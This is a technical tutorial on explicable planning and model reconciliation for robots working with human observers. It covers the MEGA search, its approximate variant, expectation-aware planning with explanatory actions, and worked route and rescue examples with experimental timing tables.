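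When all costs are whole numbers, δ is at least 1 and any α greater than *n* is enough. Otherwise, it is safer to restrict the planner to the robot's optimal plans and minimize explanation length among them than to use large weights. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as a separate version of the problem and call its solutions perfectly explicable optimal plans.

### Observers who keep learning

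No explanation of D can be monotonic, because the full set of updates would show the observer that A is cheaper. The same is true of any balanced plan that costs more than the robot's optimal plan. These plans differ in how much the observer can learn before they stop looking optimal.

After the robot has told the observer that the point on D is clear, four updates remain: two about A and two about B. The observer may learn any combination of these, so there are 16 possible states of knowledge. D looks best in nine of them. In the other seven, the observer knows that both points on A are clear, or knows that B's door is unlocked but not that its floor is gone, or both. C, with no explanation, looks best in nine of 32 possible states. A looks best in six of eight possible states after its minimally complete explanation, and in all four after its monotonic one.

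These counts show how a short explanation can leave a plan open to later objections. They are not probabilities, because the observer is more likely to learn some facts than others.

The update about D is true, but it leaves the observer wrongly believing that D is the best route. If the observer later discovers A and asks why the robot didn't take it, the robot cannot answer with a model update. It chose D because A would have taken longer to explain, which is not a fact about the initial state, the goal or the actions. The robot would have to explain the trade-off between plan cost and explanation length.

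For a single trip this may not matter, since the observer might learn about A only after the robot has arrived. Repeated trips change the calculation, because an observer who remembers an explanation doesn't need it again. Over *k* trips, the objectives become 7α*k* for C, 1 + 2α*k* for D and 2 for A, and both thresholds fall by a factor of *k*. At α = 0.3, the robot should take D for one trip but A for two. A designer who applies the formula separately to each trip will make the robot explain too little.

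Chakraborti and colleagues have longer relationships in mind. They describe a robot that can suddenly perform complex new maneuvers after a software update. To avoid alarming its user, it could reveal part of its new model and otherwise behave as before. But their objective covers only one task at a time, so it doesn't count the benefit of what the user will remember at the next one.

### Hard and soft explicability

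The second condition in the objective is strict: after the explanation, the plan must be optimal in the observer's model. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give a more general formula that turns this condition into a penalty:

w₁ · C(π, M_R) + w₂ · C(E) + w₃ · I(π, M_O + E)

Here C(E) is the cost of communicating the explanation, and I measures how inexplicable the plan still is after the explanation. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, so a designer can set w₁ to 1 and use w₂ and w₃ to weight their terms relative to the first. If the designer also requires I to be 0 and gives every update the same communication cost, the formula reduces to the original objective.

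The two versions can lead to different behavior. In the book's rescue example, which is much like the Fetch demonstration, the expected corridor is blocked and the robot can clear rubble from another passage instead. The strict condition also requires the robot to tell the commander about the corridor, but with a penalty of 50 per update, it clears the rubble and explains nothing. Sreedharan and colleagues found the same effect with their 2019 planner and call it soft explicability. When they relaxed the condition to a penalty, the robot kept its route but dropped its only explanation.

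The same choice arises with an observer who knows from the start that B's door is unlocked. After the two updates about A, this observer still sees A as 2 units worse than B. A third update, about the missing floor, would remove that gap. The strict condition requires this update. Under the penalty version, the robot gives it only if the penalty for a gap of 2 is larger than the penalty for another update.

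The shape of the penalty also matters. In the rescue example, Sreedharan and colleagues make it grow exponentially with the cost gap. A gap of 2 adds about 7 to the objective. Without any explanation, this observer would see a gap of 9 for C, which would add about 8,100.

A planner can measure inexplicability with a cost gap or with one of the plan distances used in explicable planning. Using the cost gap means assuming that the planner knows how the observer counts costs and that the observer cares only about costs. If a plan looks impossible to the observer, its cost gap is infinite, so a robot that uses the cost gap will never carry out the plan unexplained. A plan distance is normally finite, so a robot that uses one may carry out such a plan without explaining it.

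In the original example, suppose each update adds 3 to the total and the penalty for A's action distance from C is 4. Taking A without an explanation then totals 9, compared with 10 for D with its explanation, 11 for A with its explanation, and 12 for C. The robot would head for what looks to the observer like a wall, because the action distance does not distinguish an impossible plan from any other unfamiliar one. Anyone who uses a distance should probably also require the plan to be valid in the observer's updated model.

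A penalty makes sense for observers who don't notice or don't mind small inefficiencies. But it adds another weight to set, and a designer with little evidence for how heavily to weight an update will usually have even less for how heavily to weight an observer's confusion.

### Unequal prices for updates

The objective counts every update equally. Chakraborti and colleagues use length to approximate both the robot's effort to communicate an explanation and the person's effort to understand it, but either can vary from one update to another. For example, telling a commander that a named door is unlocked is easier than describing a wall gap that the floor plan doesn't show.

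The formula can account for this if the sum of the updates' weights replaces |E|. Suppose the update about D has a weight of 3, and each update about A has a weight of 1. A's explanation then has a lower total weight than D's, and A also has the lower plan cost, so D is never selected at any value of α.

Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, tried to measure such costs. Their models consist of logical rules and of facts that each have a probability, so an observer can be more or less sure of something. An explanation can change the probability of a fact, add a fact, or add or delete a rule. Each change has its own cost, and the cost of the explanation is the sum of these.

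To set the penalty for each explanation, Tang and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations from an imaginary warehouse robot and asked which one better clarified the robot's reasoning. They kept the answers of 100 people and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that turns pairwise choices into a strength for each option. They then converted each strength β into a penalty of e^(−β).

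| Change to the observer's model | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| Add a fact | 0.87 |
| Change a probability | 0.98 |
| Add a rule | 1.02 |
| Delete a rule | 1.15 |

The different kinds of update have similar weights, which offers some support for simply counting updates. Even in the most extreme case, where the shorter explanation only deletes rules and the longer one only adds facts, three deletions have a slightly lower total weight than four additions. A longer explanation can have the lower total weight only if the shorter one has at least four updates.

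But these figures are weak evidence about effort. In a Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of two such figures gives the odds that people prefer one option to the other. The ratio of the highest to the lowest is about 1.32, so the fitted model predicts that people prefer an added fact to a deleted rule about 57% of the time. This doesn't show that deleting a rule takes 32% more effort to understand, or that the total effort for several updates is the sum of the effort for each. Tang and colleagues call the setup one feasible way to evaluate explanation cost. The figures also don't show how any of these changes compares with a minute of a robot's time, so a designer would still have to choose α.

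### Setting the weight

Chakraborti and colleagues leave the choice of α to the designer. The most direct way to set it is to decide how much extra plan cost is acceptable to spare the observer one update. If the route costs are in minutes and the designer would accept a delay of up to 4 minutes, α is 0.25 and the robot takes D. This decision is easier when plan cost measures something the observer also cares about, such as time. If it measures battery charge, the designer has to compare the robot's energy with a person's attention, and there may be no natural rate for converting between them.

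It also helps to look at the available routes before choosing α. A designer who picks D from the three routes values an update at between 2 and 5 units of cost, and any α between 0.2 and 0.5 will reproduce that choice. The rescue maps that Chakraborti and colleagues used in a study with human participants give a rough sense of scale. The robot's optimal plans on those maps had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 updates. Balanced plans cost 8.5 and needed one update, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. On these averages, a balanced plan is best if an update is worth between 2 and 7.5 units of cost. The averages come from different sets of maps, so a designer should not copy this range directly.

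If the designer is mainly concerned with a limit, such as the capacity of a radio link or a deadline for reaching the room, a cap on explanation length or plan cost expresses it better than a weight. Where a weight is appropriate, it need not stay fixed. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could change α with its situation, for example when it can communicate more.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, proposed that a robot could also learn α by interacting with a particular person, since people differ in how much explanation they want. It left the method to future research. The thresholds suggest a simple starting point, because each choice between two options narrows the range of possible values for α. If a commander prefers D with one update to A with two, an update is worth more than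 2 units to them. If they then prefer D to C, it is worth less than 5. But the commander has to see all the options to make such a choice, and by then the robot has already explained A.

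## Searching over possible observer models

The weighted objective ranks plans C, D and A, but a planner first has to find them. A person can list four routes by hand, but a larger task has too many plans to list, and each explanation changes which of them the observer would accept. MEGA, the planner that Chakraborti and colleagues built for this objective, searches over observer models instead. For each model the observer could hold after hearing some set of true updates, it finds the plan the observer would then expect and calculates that plan's cost to the robot.

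The name stands for Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues also use it for the older search that explains a fixed plan.

### The steps

1. Find C*(M_R), the cost of the robot's own best plan.
2. Put the observer's model in a queue with an empty explanation.
3. Take out a model with the shortest explanation.
4. Find all the optimal plans in that model and pick the one that costs the robot least. The model's score is |E| plus α times that plan's extra cost, or infinity if the robot cannot execute any of the plans.
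5. If the score is at least as good as the best so far, record the model and its plan.
6. If the plan from step 4 is also optimal for the robot, stop and return the recorded plan and explanation.
7. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining difference by applying that one update, put the new models in the queue, and return to step 3.

The search may return a plan it found at an earlier model than the one where it ends. For the four routes, it always ends at the model in which the observer expects A, but at α = 0.3 it returns D, which it recorded earlier with a better score.

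Because step 5 accepts ties, a later model replaces an earlier one with the same score. At α = 0.5, D and A both score 2, so the planner returns A, which has the longer explanation. A designer who prefers shorter explanations should accept only strict improvements.

Different orders of the same updates lead to the same model, so the program has to detect duplicates. The published pseudocode compares each new model with those the search has already examined, but not with those still in the queue. A literal implementation would queue a model with *k* updates up to *k*! times, once for each order. Checking the queue as well avoids these duplicates.

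### The search on the four routes

| Updates the observer has heard | Number of models | Plan they expect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | C | 7α |
| the point on D | 1 | D | 1 + 2α |
| B's door | 1 | B | infinite |
| one point on A, or B's floor | 3 | C | 1 + 7α |
| both points on A | 1 | A | 2 |
| the point on D, plus one point on A or B's floor | 3 | D | 2 + 2α |
| B's door, plus one point on A or the point on D | 3 | B | infinite |
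| B's floor, plus B's door or one point on A | 3 | C | 2 + 7α |

The starting model yields C, one update can yield D, and two can yield A. The search stops there because A is the robot's own best plan.

If the robot reveals only that B's door is unlocked, the observer expects B. The robot can't execute B, so this model has an infinite score. The search still has to expand it, because a further update could lead to a plan that the robot can execute.

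If the observer knew about the door from the start, the search would begin in this position. Without explanations, the robot would have no plan that this observer considered best. MEGA finds that the robot can take C after one update about the floor, D after two, or A after three.

With the original observer, the search examines 7 to 16 of the 32 possible models, the same range as in the fixed-plan search that explains A.

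Choosing the plan and the explanation together never makes MEGA consider longer explanations than a fixed-plan search run on one of the robot's optimal plans, because any model that ends the fixed-plan search also passes MEGA's stopping test. The extra work is in step 4, where MEGA has to compare all the optimal plans in each model.

### Why the search can stop

Suppose the search stops at a model whose explanation has *k* updates. The plan from step 4 is optimal for the robot, so its extra cost is 0 and the model's score is exactly *k*. The search takes models from the queue in order of explanation length, so every model it has not yet examined needs at least *k* updates. The plan in such a model cannot cost the robot less than C*(M_R), which is the lowest cost of any valid plan. As long as α is not negative,

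|E| + α · (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)) ≥ *k* + α · 0 = *k*

No unexamined model can score below *k*, and the search has already recorded a score of *k* or lower. If the robot has any valid plan, the search must also end, because applying every update makes the observer's model identical to the robot's. The proof also holds for updates of unequal weight if no weight is negative and the queue is ordered by total weight.

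Chakraborti and colleagues write that the search ends only after exhausting every model with a minimally complete explanation, but their pseudocode returns at the first such model, and the proof does not need the others. Anyone who wants every solution with the best score would have to finish testing the models with explanations of that length. This may be worthwhile, since the paper notes that solutions with equal scores can differ in how useful they are to a person.

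The proof depends on the order of the queue, so MEGA can't safely borrow every shortcut from the fixed-plan search. One shortcut gives priority to updates that concern the robot's plan or the plan the observer currently expects. It is safe for ordering models of equal length, but in 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues also described it as assigning very large values to all other updates, which would send them to the back of the queue. If the robot's plan is A and the observer expects C, the update about D concerns neither plan, so the search would reach the model for A without examining the one for D. At α = 0.3, it would return A with a score of 2, although D scores 1.6.

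### One search for every trade-off weight

Only a model's score depends on α, not the search order or the stopping test. The planner can compute the score from the explanation's length and the plan's extra cost. If it stores these two numbers for each model it examines, it can rescore the models for a new α without further planning. The published pseudocode keeps only the best model for the current α, so an implementer has to add this storage.

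A planner only needs to store the lowest-cost plan for each explanation length. For the four routes, these plans are C, D and A. The list also includes sensible options that no weight selects, such as D if its cost were 10, so a planner that caps the explanation length can use the same list.

A robot could therefore run the search before a mission and adjust α during it. If either model changes, it has to search again.

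A planner that needs an answer for only one value of α can often stop sooner, though it then won't have the complete list of options. No unexamined model can score below its explanation length, so the planner can stop once the best score so far is no higher than the length of the next explanation in the queue. At α = 0.1, C scores 0.7 and the next explanation has one update, so the search can stop after one model. At α = 0.3, it can stop after six models, when D has scored 1.6 and only explanations of two or more updates remain. At α = 0.6, it still has to reach the model for A.

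### Ties between optimal plans

Step 4 has to consider every optimal plan in a model because the observer may see two plans as equally good when the robot can execute only one of them. A planner that checks only the other could miss a solution. Listing all the optimal plans can take a long time. For example, a plan with ten actions that the robot can perform in any order has 3,628,800 versions, all with the same cost.

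Chakraborti and colleagues therefore implemented a simpler version, MEGA-approx, which checks only the first optimal plan the planner finds in each model. In the original route example, the four routes have different costs, so no model has more than one optimal plan and both versions return the same answer.

The example could also include a fifth route, F. It has collapsed, but the observer believes it is open at a cost of 12. Before any explanation, the observer considers C and F equally good. If the planner returns F, MEGA-approx gives the starting model an infinite score and does not detect that C needs no explanation. At α = 0.1, it then returns D with one update and a score of 1.2, while MEGA returns C with a score of 0.7. The same failure can occur at α = 0, where MEGA guarantees the shortest explanation of all.

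The approximation can also lengthen the search. Suppose the observer believes that F costs 5. After the two updates about A, the observer sees A and F as equally good, and MEGA stops. If the planner returns F to MEGA-approx, the search has to continue to explanations with three updates, the third being that F is blocked. Six differences give 64 possible models, of which MEGA examines between 8 and 22 and MEGA-approx at least 23.

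MEGA-approx always returns a plan that the robot can execute if one exists, because in the worst case it reaches the full set of updates, where every optimal plan in the observer's model is also optimal for the robot. It doesn't guarantee the best score or the shortest explanation. An intermediate version could check the first hundred optimal plans in each model, which would recover some of the missed solutions but wouldn't guarantee the best score or the shortest explanation either.

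The short conference version by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, claimed to guarantee the smallest possible explanation, but its pseudocode checked only one optimal plan per model. The 2019 paper corrected this by adding the loop over all optimal plans and stating that the approximate version loses the guarantee.

### The Rover and Barman experiments

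Chakraborti and colleagues tested MEGA-approx on the Mars rover with its overcautious Martian observer and on a second domain, Barman. They adapted both from the 2011 International Planning Competition.

In Barman, a two-handed robot mixes cocktails. The robot can fill a shot glass or use a shaker while both hands are occupied, but the onlookers think it needs one hand free. They expect it to fill the glass, pour it into the shaker, refill it, pour again, put the glass down and then pick up the shaker. The robot can instead pick up both at the start and keep holding them. As in the rover domain, the explanations grew longer as α rose.

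The researchers used three problems in each domain and varied the number of differences between the two models. The table gives the number of updates in the explanation, followed by the run time in seconds.

| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 0 updates, 1.2 s | 1 update, 5.8 s | 3 updates, 144 s |
| Rover 2 | 1 update, 1.8 s | 5 updates, 126 s | 6 updates, 1,062 s |
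| Rover 3 | 0 updates, 8.4 s | 2 updates, 10 s | 3 updates, 53 s |
| Barman 1 | 2 updates, 19 s | 6 updates, 164 s | 6 updates, 5,576 s |
| Barman 2 | 2 updates, 2.4 s | 4 updates, 58 s | 6 updates, 953 s |
| Barman 3 | 2 updates, 45 s | 5 updates, 4,184 s | 6 updates, 5,062 s |

With ten differences, the robot could leave out between four and seven of them, but the time rose steeply in most problems. Even with MEGA-approx, the faster, approximate version, the time for Barman 1 increased from 19 seconds with two differences to more than an hour and a half with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the times as comparable with those of the fixed-plan search, even though MEGA-approx also has to choose the plan.

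### Where the time goes

The run time is roughly the number of models the search examines multiplied by the time it takes to plan in each. If there are *n* differences and the search stops at *k* updates, it examines every model with fewer than *k* updates and at least one with exactly *k*. It therefore examines at most

1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + … + C(*n*, *k*)

models, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* updates from *n*. The length of the explanation can matter more than the number of differences. With 20 differences, a search that stops at two updates examines at most 211 models, while one that stops at six may examine 60,460. At one second per model, that is the difference between three and a half minutes and 17 hours.

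The formula lets us estimate how much of the time spent on the Barman problems came from each source. The estimates below assume that each search stopped at the explanation length in the previous table and never tested a model twice.

| Problem | Differences | Models examined | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Barman 1 | 7 | 121–127 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Barman 1 | 10 | 639–848 | 6.6–8.7 |
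| Barman 2 | 10 | 639–848 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Barman 3 | 7 | 100–120 | 35–42 |
| Barman 3 | 10 | 639–848 | 6.0–7.9 |

In Barman 1, the increase in time from two differences to ten came mostly from the number of models examined, which grew at least 160-fold while the time per model less than doubled. At ten differences, the number of models was in the same range for Barman 1 and Barman 2, but Barman 1 took almost six times as long, so most of that gap must come from the planning. In Barman 3, the search examined at least five times as many models with ten differences as with seven but took only about a fifth longer, because planning in each model was much faster on average.

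A faster optimal planner reduces the time spent on each model but not the number of models. A computer with several processors can also test models with explanations of equal length in parallel, because these models do not depend on one another.

The number of models depends partly on how the designer writes them. In their 2017 experiments on fixed plans, Chakraborti and colleagues applied updates to general action descriptions, so one update such as "driving requires a tucked arm" would cover every journey. With ten locations, writing a separate update for each journey would take 90 updates instead of one.

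In an earlier version of the *Balancing* paper, Chakraborti and colleagues named better heuristics for this search as one of the main challenges ahead.

### When to use it

MEGA suits tasks where short explanations are likely to be enough and an ordinary planner finds an optimal plan in about a second. A builder can estimate the search time in advance by timing the planner on the observer's model and the robot's, then multiplying by the number of models to be searched for the longest explanation they expect. The estimate is rough because the time per model varied so much in Barman.

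It is also a good choice when the designer is unsure about α or expects to change it, because one search provides the whole list of options. The robot searches before it acts, so an explanation is ready if the observer asks for one. This approach suits the collapsed building if the robot has a few minutes at the entrance and the structure has stopped shifting.

Searching over models is a poor choice when the shortest explanations contain six or more updates, when each plan takes minutes to compute, or when the models change before the search finishes. Tasks with many interchangeable optimal plans are also difficult, because the complete search becomes slow and the approximate search may miss good solutions.

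MEGA also treats an explanation as an unordered set of statements, separate from the plan. It therefore cannot delay mentioning D's cleared point until the robot gets there, or leave out that a door is unlocked because the observer will see the robot open it. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search over model differences by making the explanation part of the plan.

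## Building explanations into the plan as actions

Telling an observer something takes a robot time and effort, much as driving down a corridor does. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues therefore treat each model update as an action with its own cost in *Planning with Explanatory Actions* (2019). The planner can then combine these explanatory actions with task actions in a single self-explaining plan. Their 2020 conference paper, *Expectation-Aware Planning*, develops the idea further.

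For the four routes, a self-explaining plan might have two actions, telling the observer that the point on D is clear and then taking D. If each explanatory action costs 4 (a trade-off weight of 0.25), the whole plan costs 4 + 7 = 11. A planner that minimizes total cost therefore trades off plan cost against explanation length. Updates can also have different costs, since each one is a separate action.

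### One plan for two models

An expectation-aware planning problem consists of the robot's model, M_R, and the observer's model, M_O. A solution is a plan π and a set of model updates E such that π is valid in both M_R and M_O + E. This requirement is weaker than MEGA's because the plan only has to be valid in the observer's updated model, not optimal.

*A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse robot that takes a roundabout route because it cannot use the shorter one. Its supervisor doesn't know this and may have made arrangements that depend on the shorter route. If the supervisor also thinks the detour is passable, the route meets the definition without any explanation, but the supervisor is still confused. The planner needs a separate optimality test to prevent this.

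Epistemic planning takes account of what others know or believe. In its most general form it is undecidable, but the robot's problem is much simpler. The observer only watches, and sees every action. The robot knows everything the observer believes, and the observer takes each fact to be either true or false. The planner doesn't have to handle long chains of beliefs about beliefs. Under such restrictions, a method that Muise and colleagues published in 2015 can turn an epistemic planning problem into a classical one. Sreedharan and colleagues adapt this method.

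### Translating the problem

The translated problem contains all the facts in the original and adds three kinds of new ones:

- a belief copy of each fact *f*, written bel(*f*), which is true when the observer believes *f*;
- a switch for each model element that the robot can explain, which is on when that element is part of the observer's model;
- two markers, one for the start of the plan and one for its successful end.

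One belief copy per fact is enough because the observer is never unsure. If the observer could be unsure whether B's door is locked, the planner would need two belief facts, one for believing it is unlocked and one for believing it is locked.

Explaining an element missing from the observer's model turns its switch from off to on, and explaining a mistake in the model turns the mistaken element's switch from on to off.

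Suppose a robot can move from point p1 to point p2 only if the path between them is clear. The observer knows about the move but thinks the robot can drive over any debris, so their version of the action lacks one precondition. The translated move looks like this:

| Part of the action | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | at(p1) | the robot has to be at p1 |
| Precondition | clear(p1, p2) | the path has to be clear |
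| Precondition | bel(at(p1)) | the observer also requires this |
| Precondition | if the switch is on, bel(clear(p1, p2)) | the observer requires this only after the explanation |
| Effect | at(p2) becomes true, at(p1) false | the robot moves |
| Effect | bel(at(p2)) becomes true, bel(at(p1)) false | the observer believes that it has moved |

The matching explanatory action has no preconditions, and its only effect is to turn the switch on. The robot performs it by telling the observer that this move requires a clear path.

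The translated move can run only if the robot can make it and the observer believes that it can. The robot's preconditions apply regardless of the switch, because explaining a blocked path does not clear it. An implementer should follow the 2019 formula, because the corresponding formula in the book by Sreedharan and colleagues starts with the observer's preconditions instead of the robot's, which would let this robot drive into debris. The worked example beside the book's formula has the correct preconditions.

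Effects work in the same way. When the Fetch robot tucks its arm, its torso goes down, but the observer doesn't know that tucking has this effect. In the translated action, the torso always goes down, but the observer's belief about the torso changes only if the relevant switch is on. The planner can therefore represent a state in which the torso is down but the observer thinks it is still up.

A special action at the start of the plan sets the robot's initial facts, the observer's initial beliefs and the switches for the observer's mistakes. Another special action at the end checks that the robot has reached its goal and that the observer believes it has. If the observer wrongly thinks the robot must also bring back a sample, the robot can either correct that belief or bring one back.

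The published start action is incomplete for differences in the initial state, such as all five in the route example. It copies the observer's initial beliefs but gives none of them a switch, even though the published example plans include explanations of such beliefs. The simplest repair is to let the explanatory action change the belief copy directly, so that telling the observer about the point on D makes bel(the point on D is clear) true. This works as long as no earlier action has changed the fact itself.

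The 2019 paper assumes that both models give each action the same cost. Its translation therefore has no explanatory action for correcting a mistaken cost, although Chakraborti and colleagues count action costs among the elements of a model.

Explanatory actions can have their own preconditions. If the radio works only near the entrance, the designer can require the robot to be there when it gives an explanation. If the robot can either speak or project an image onto the floor, the designer can define two actions for the same update, with different costs.

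### What the translation guarantees

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that every valid plan for the translated problem gives a valid solution to the original one, with the task actions forming the plan π and the model updates forming the explanation E. Completeness means that every solution to the original problem has a corresponding plan in the translated one.

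The simplest case is a plan in which all the explanations come first. The translation is sound because each task action in the translated plan must meet both the robot's preconditions and the observer's preconditions as they stand after the explanation, so π is valid in both the robot's model and M_O + E. It is complete because any solution can be turned into a translated plan by placing an explanatory action for each update in E before π. Every precondition then holds for both the robot and the observer.

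An optimal classical planner will therefore find the pair with the lowest combined cost among all pairs that make the plan valid in both models. If the robot has any valid plan, at least one such pair exists, because giving every update makes the two models identical. Deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

Completeness depends on having an explanatory action for every possible update. A designer may leave out actions for updates the robot cannot communicate. The planner may then miss a solution that exists in theory, but the robot could not have carried it out anyway.

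### Epistemic side effects

An observer also learns by watching. If they think a door is locked and then see the robot open it, they learn that it was unlocked, and the robot doesn't need to tell them. This change in the observer's beliefs is an epistemic side effect of an ordinary task action.

To include it in the translation, the designer writes the opening of the door as a conditional effect, so the door opens only if it is unlocked. The designer adds two more effects under the same condition, which make the observer believe that the door is open and that it was unlocked. The robot can then go through the door without giving any explanation.

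If the designer made "the door is unlocked" a precondition of opening the door, the translated action would also require the observer to believe it, so the robot would have to explain that the door is unlocked before opening it. With a conditional effect instead, the observer believes the robot can try the handle, even if they expect nothing to happen.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest limiting this kind of inference to conditions that the observer cannot see directly, and preferably to those involving facts that the plan has not used before. Otherwise the planner might rely on the observer to reason backward through a long series of actions.

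Effects that the observer can see are simpler to handle. If the observer can see the Fetch robot's torso go down, the planner can immediately update the observer's belief about the torso. The planner can also turn on the switch for the general fact that tucking the arm lowers the torso, unless the observer might suspect that this happens only under certain conditions.

All of this helps only if the observer sees the robot carry out its planned actions, either in the building or in a simulation. Presenting a list of the actions in advance is not enough.

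Side effects can also make a plan harder to understand. If the robot pushes B's door open on its way to route A, perhaps to listen for survivors, the observer learns that the door is unlocked but not that the floor behind it is gone. The robot then also has to mention the missing floor, or choosing A will look like a mistake. A planner has to account for these side effects, or it will underestimate how much the robot needs to explain.

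### Testing for optimality

The translation by itself only ensures that the observer sees the plan as valid. Even the lowest-cost translated plan may contain too little explanation. For example, explaining the missing precondition on the move from p1 to p2 turns on a switch that adds a requirement to the move and removes none. A planner that minimizes cost subject only to validity would never include that explanation.

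Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a test that runs when the planner reaches the goal. The planner extracts the task actions and checks whether they form an optimal plan in the observer's updated model. If they don't, it rejects the translated plan and continues searching. When the search produces plans in order of increasing total cost, the first plan to pass has the lowest total cost of any that would pass.

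In the original route example, this test changes nothing, because each route that looks valid after the shortest explanation for it also looks optimal. But consider the observer who knows from the start that B's door is unlocked, and let each update cost 4. This observer expects B at a cost of 3, and four differences remain. The planner would consider these plans:

| Total cost | Plan | Updates | Observer's best plan | Result |
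|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | D | the point on D | B, cost 3 | reject |
| 12 | C | none | B, cost 3 | reject |
| 13 | A | both points on A | B, cost 3 | reject |
| 15 | D | the point on D and one point on A | B, cost 3 | reject |
| 15 | D | the point on D and B's floor | D, cost 7 | accept |

The row with one point on A represents two plans, one for each point. The planner runs four to six tests before it accepts D with two updates, depending on how it breaks the tie at 15. For the same observer, MEGA would plan in 12 to 15 of the 16 possible observer models, because it stops only when the observer expects A.

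Each test can take a lot of computation, since the planner has to find the cost of an optimal plan in the observer's updated model. But it only has to do this once for each set of updates. If it stores the result, it can judge any later plan with the same updates by comparing two numbers. With *n* differences there are 2^*n* possible sets, so in the worst case the planner has to consider as many observer models as MEGA does.

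The test also exposes a weakness in the search. Planning heuristics, which estimate a plan's remaining cost, can favor an update about D because it helps the robot use D. They don't favor the update about B's floor, which only rules out another route. In the table, they therefore give the planner no basis for trying that update before the ones about A. With dozens of irrelevant differences, the planner could try many useless explanations before finding the right one. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest designing heuristics that take optimality into account, but their own planner uses the simple test.

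Unlike MEGA, the new method doesn't need to list every optimal plan in each observer model, because the translated problem excludes plans that the robot cannot execute and the optimality test compares only costs. If the observer also believed that the collapsed route F was usable at a cost of 12, MEGA-approx could overlook C. The new planner would find C and accept it, because C costs 12, the same as the observer's best plan.

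### Prices that preserve the robot's best plan

Sometimes the designer wants the robot to keep to its own optimal plan and use explanations only to justify it. The designer can do this by setting the costs of updates low enough that the total for all possible updates, *S*, does not exceed δ, the difference in cost between the robot's best plan and its next-best. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that the lowest-cost plan to pass the optimality test is then optimal for the robot and comes with a minimally complete explanation. If the robot has several optimal plans, the planner picks one whose explanation has the lowest cost.

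The book's proof assumes that the best plan and its explanation together cost strictly less than any alternative, but the condition doesn't ensure this when *S* = δ. A best plan that needs every update can then tie with a plan that needs none. A designer should therefore use *S* < δ or have the planner break ties in favor of the lower task cost.

The condition is often much stricter than necessary. In the original route example, δ is 2 and there are five differences, so the strict version requires a penalty below 0.4 per update, but the robot keeps to A at any penalty below 2. The gap arises because the condition also covers the case where the best plan needs every update and a rival needs none, while in this example A needs two updates and D needs one.

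### Two ways through a damaged building

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the planner with a search-and-rescue robot that has to get from point P1 to point P17. Its commander has an outdated map and believes that the path from P16 to P17 is clear, that fire blocks the path from P2 to P3, and that a door near P8 is locked. In fact, the first path is blocked, the second is clear, and the door is unlocked. Both the robot and the commander know about rubble between P5 and P6 that the robot can clear.

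An ordinary move and opening the door each cost 10, going through the door costs 20, and clearing the rubble costs 50. The commander expects the robot to go through P7 and on to P16 and P17, but the robot cannot finish that route.

The robot's best plan goes through P2 and P3. It takes eight moves and costs 80:

P1 → P2 → P3 → P4 → P11 → P13 → P14 → P18 → P17

The commander needs two updates to see this plan as optimal. The first is that the path from P2 to P3 is clear, which makes the plan valid. The second is that the path from P16 to P17 is blocked, which rules out the route the commander expected. Without the optimality test, the planner would include only the first.

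The alternative goes through the door:

P1 → P7 → P8 → door → P9 → P10 → P13 → P14 → P18 → P17

This route has seven ordinary moves, which cost 70, plus 10 to open the door and 20 to go through it, for a total of 100. The robot still has to explain that the path from P16 to P17 is blocked. (One passage in the paper places this blockage between P15 and P16, but the printed plans and the map both show it between P16 and P17.) The robot doesn't have to explain the door, because the commander will see it open.

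| Route | Plan cost | Updates | Total at 1 per update | Total at 20 | Total at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through P2 and P3 | 80 | 2 | **82** | **120** | 280 |
| Through the door | 100 | 1 | 101 | **120** | **200** |

The two routes have the same total cost when 80 + 2*p* = 100 + *p*, which gives a cost *p* of 20 per update. When Sreedharan and colleagues ran the planner with *p* set to 1, it chose the route through P2 and P3. With *p* set to 100, it chose the door.

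The door route is competitive only because of its epistemic side effect. If the robot had to explain that the door was unlocked, this route would need two updates, the same number as the 80-cost route. Since it costs 100, MEGA would never choose it, whatever the penalty per update. When that penalty is high, MEGA would have the robot clear the rubble instead, since that plan needs only the update about P16 and P17.

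This example also shows that the price condition is conservative. Every action cost is a multiple of 10, so δ is at least 10. With three possible updates, any price below about 3.3 is guaranteed to keep the robot on its best plan, but in this comparison the robot keeps that plan until the price reaches 20.

Under soft explicability, which replaces the optimality requirement with a penalty, the robot still goes through the door at the high cost but no longer mentions the blocked path. Omitting that update reduces the total cost by 100, so the robot omits it whenever the added penalty is less than 100. The commander still thinks the path from P16 to P17 is clear and may wonder why the robot didn't use it.

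The book attaches the penalty to the last action of the translated plan. The planner no longer rejects plans that look suboptimal, but it still has to plan in the commander's model, because the penalty depends on how good the commander's expected plan is.

### Comparison with MEGA-approx

To measure speed, Sreedharan and colleagues compared the new planner with MEGA-approx on five standard planning domains. They made three altered models for each domain and paired each model with five problems, giving 15 tests per domain. The models had ten random differences in most domains and five in Gripper and Driverlog. Each explanatory action cost twice as much as an ordinary one, and all explanations had to come at the start of the plan.

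| Domain | Solved, new planner | Solved, MEGA-approx | Average time, new planner | Average time, MEGA-approx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 569 s | 2,319 s |
| Elevator | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 59 s | 3,382 s |
| Gripper | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2,302 s | 2,094 s |
| Driverlog | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 2,740 s | 3,159 s |
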